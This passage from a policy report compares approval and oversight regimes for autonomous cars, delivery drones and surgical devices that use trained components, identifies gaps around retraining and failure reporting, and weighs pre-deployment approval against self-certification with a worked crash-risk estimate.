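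| UK cars | Government authorises the vehicle | Penalties, suspension, no-blame investigation | Full operation planned for late 2027 |
| EU cars | Authority reviews safety evidence | Reports in service; approval can end | In force since 2022 |
| US delivery drones | FAA approves the operator and its exemptions | FAA can stop flights or review a repair | In force; Part 108 awaited |
| US surgical devices | Maker shows equivalence to an older device | Adverse event reports, recall | In force |
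| EU surgical devices | Notified body certifies the device | Serious incident reports, inspections | In force; AI duties delayed to 2028 |

None of these rules sets a numerical limit on how often a trained detector may miss a child, a cable or an artery. Regulators have reasons to avoid one, because missing an object in one frame may be harmless if the car checks again a tenth of a second later, and a limit suited to today's models might be too lenient in two years. But a regulator could require each company to set and justify its own limit for every listed danger, and to report when the system exceeds it.

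Another gap concerns retraining. The SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case for each "version" of a driving system but doesn't define the word. If every retrained model counts as a new version, a company may have to revise its safety case every few weeks. If only a new generation of hardware counts, the software that made Waymo's cars pass school buses could have been released under an old safety case. A workable definition might count a model as a new version if it behaves differently in any situation the safety case relies on.

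A company also doesn't have to tell the public whether a faulty component was trained. Adding that question to recall and adverse event forms would take little effort and would let researchers count failures of trained components for the first time.

### The dispute over approval before deployment

Developers generally want regulators to specify results, such as a low injury rate, and let developers choose the design. One company could then rely on cameras and another on lidar, if both proved safe. This approach would also avoid tying the rules to current technology. NHTSA accepts part of this argument. It found that fixed conditions for exempted vehicles were often impractical because the software and its ODD kept changing.

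Delaying approval can also cause harm. If a company's cars are safer than human drivers, people who drive the same trips while it waits for approval will have more crashes. The delay also affects people who can't drive. Covington reports that groups representing blind and disabled people supported Zoox's application, as did Mothers Against Drunk Driving, while organised labour was among the critics.

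Critics answer that self-certification leaves the public to discover faults. For example, Waymo's cars passed school buses in traffic before any regulator had examined the software that caused it. Companies also choose most of their own safety criteria and hold nearly all the data, which is why the NTSB wants mandatory mileage figures and Consumer Reports wants fuller crash reports.

Each side's case depends partly on how likely an untested fleet is to be dangerous. Suppose a new company's cars would drive 10 million miles during an approval process. Human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over that distance. If the cars were as safe as Waymo's, they would have 7, so waiting would lead to 31 more injury crashes. If they were three times as dangerous as human drivers, they would have 113, so waiting would prevent 75. Deploying at once does less harm on average only if the probability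 of a dangerous fleet is below about 29%.

That calculation changes if developers must report crashes and miles. A fleet this dangerous would have about 11 injury crashes in its first million miles, compared with four for human drivers. If regulators saw those figures and stopped the fleet then, it would have caused seven or eight extra crashes instead of 75, and the threshold would rise to about 80%. Developers who want faster deployment therefore have a good reason to accept mandatory reporting and a small first fleet.

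Approval in advance does not guarantee safety either. The FAA had approved Amazon's delivery operations before the company's drones hit the crane, the cables and the apartment building. Reviewers can check only for dangers that someone has thought to list. But for a known danger, such as passing a stopped school bus, a regulator could require staged or simulated tests before release without delaying release until the cars' driving has been fully evaluated.
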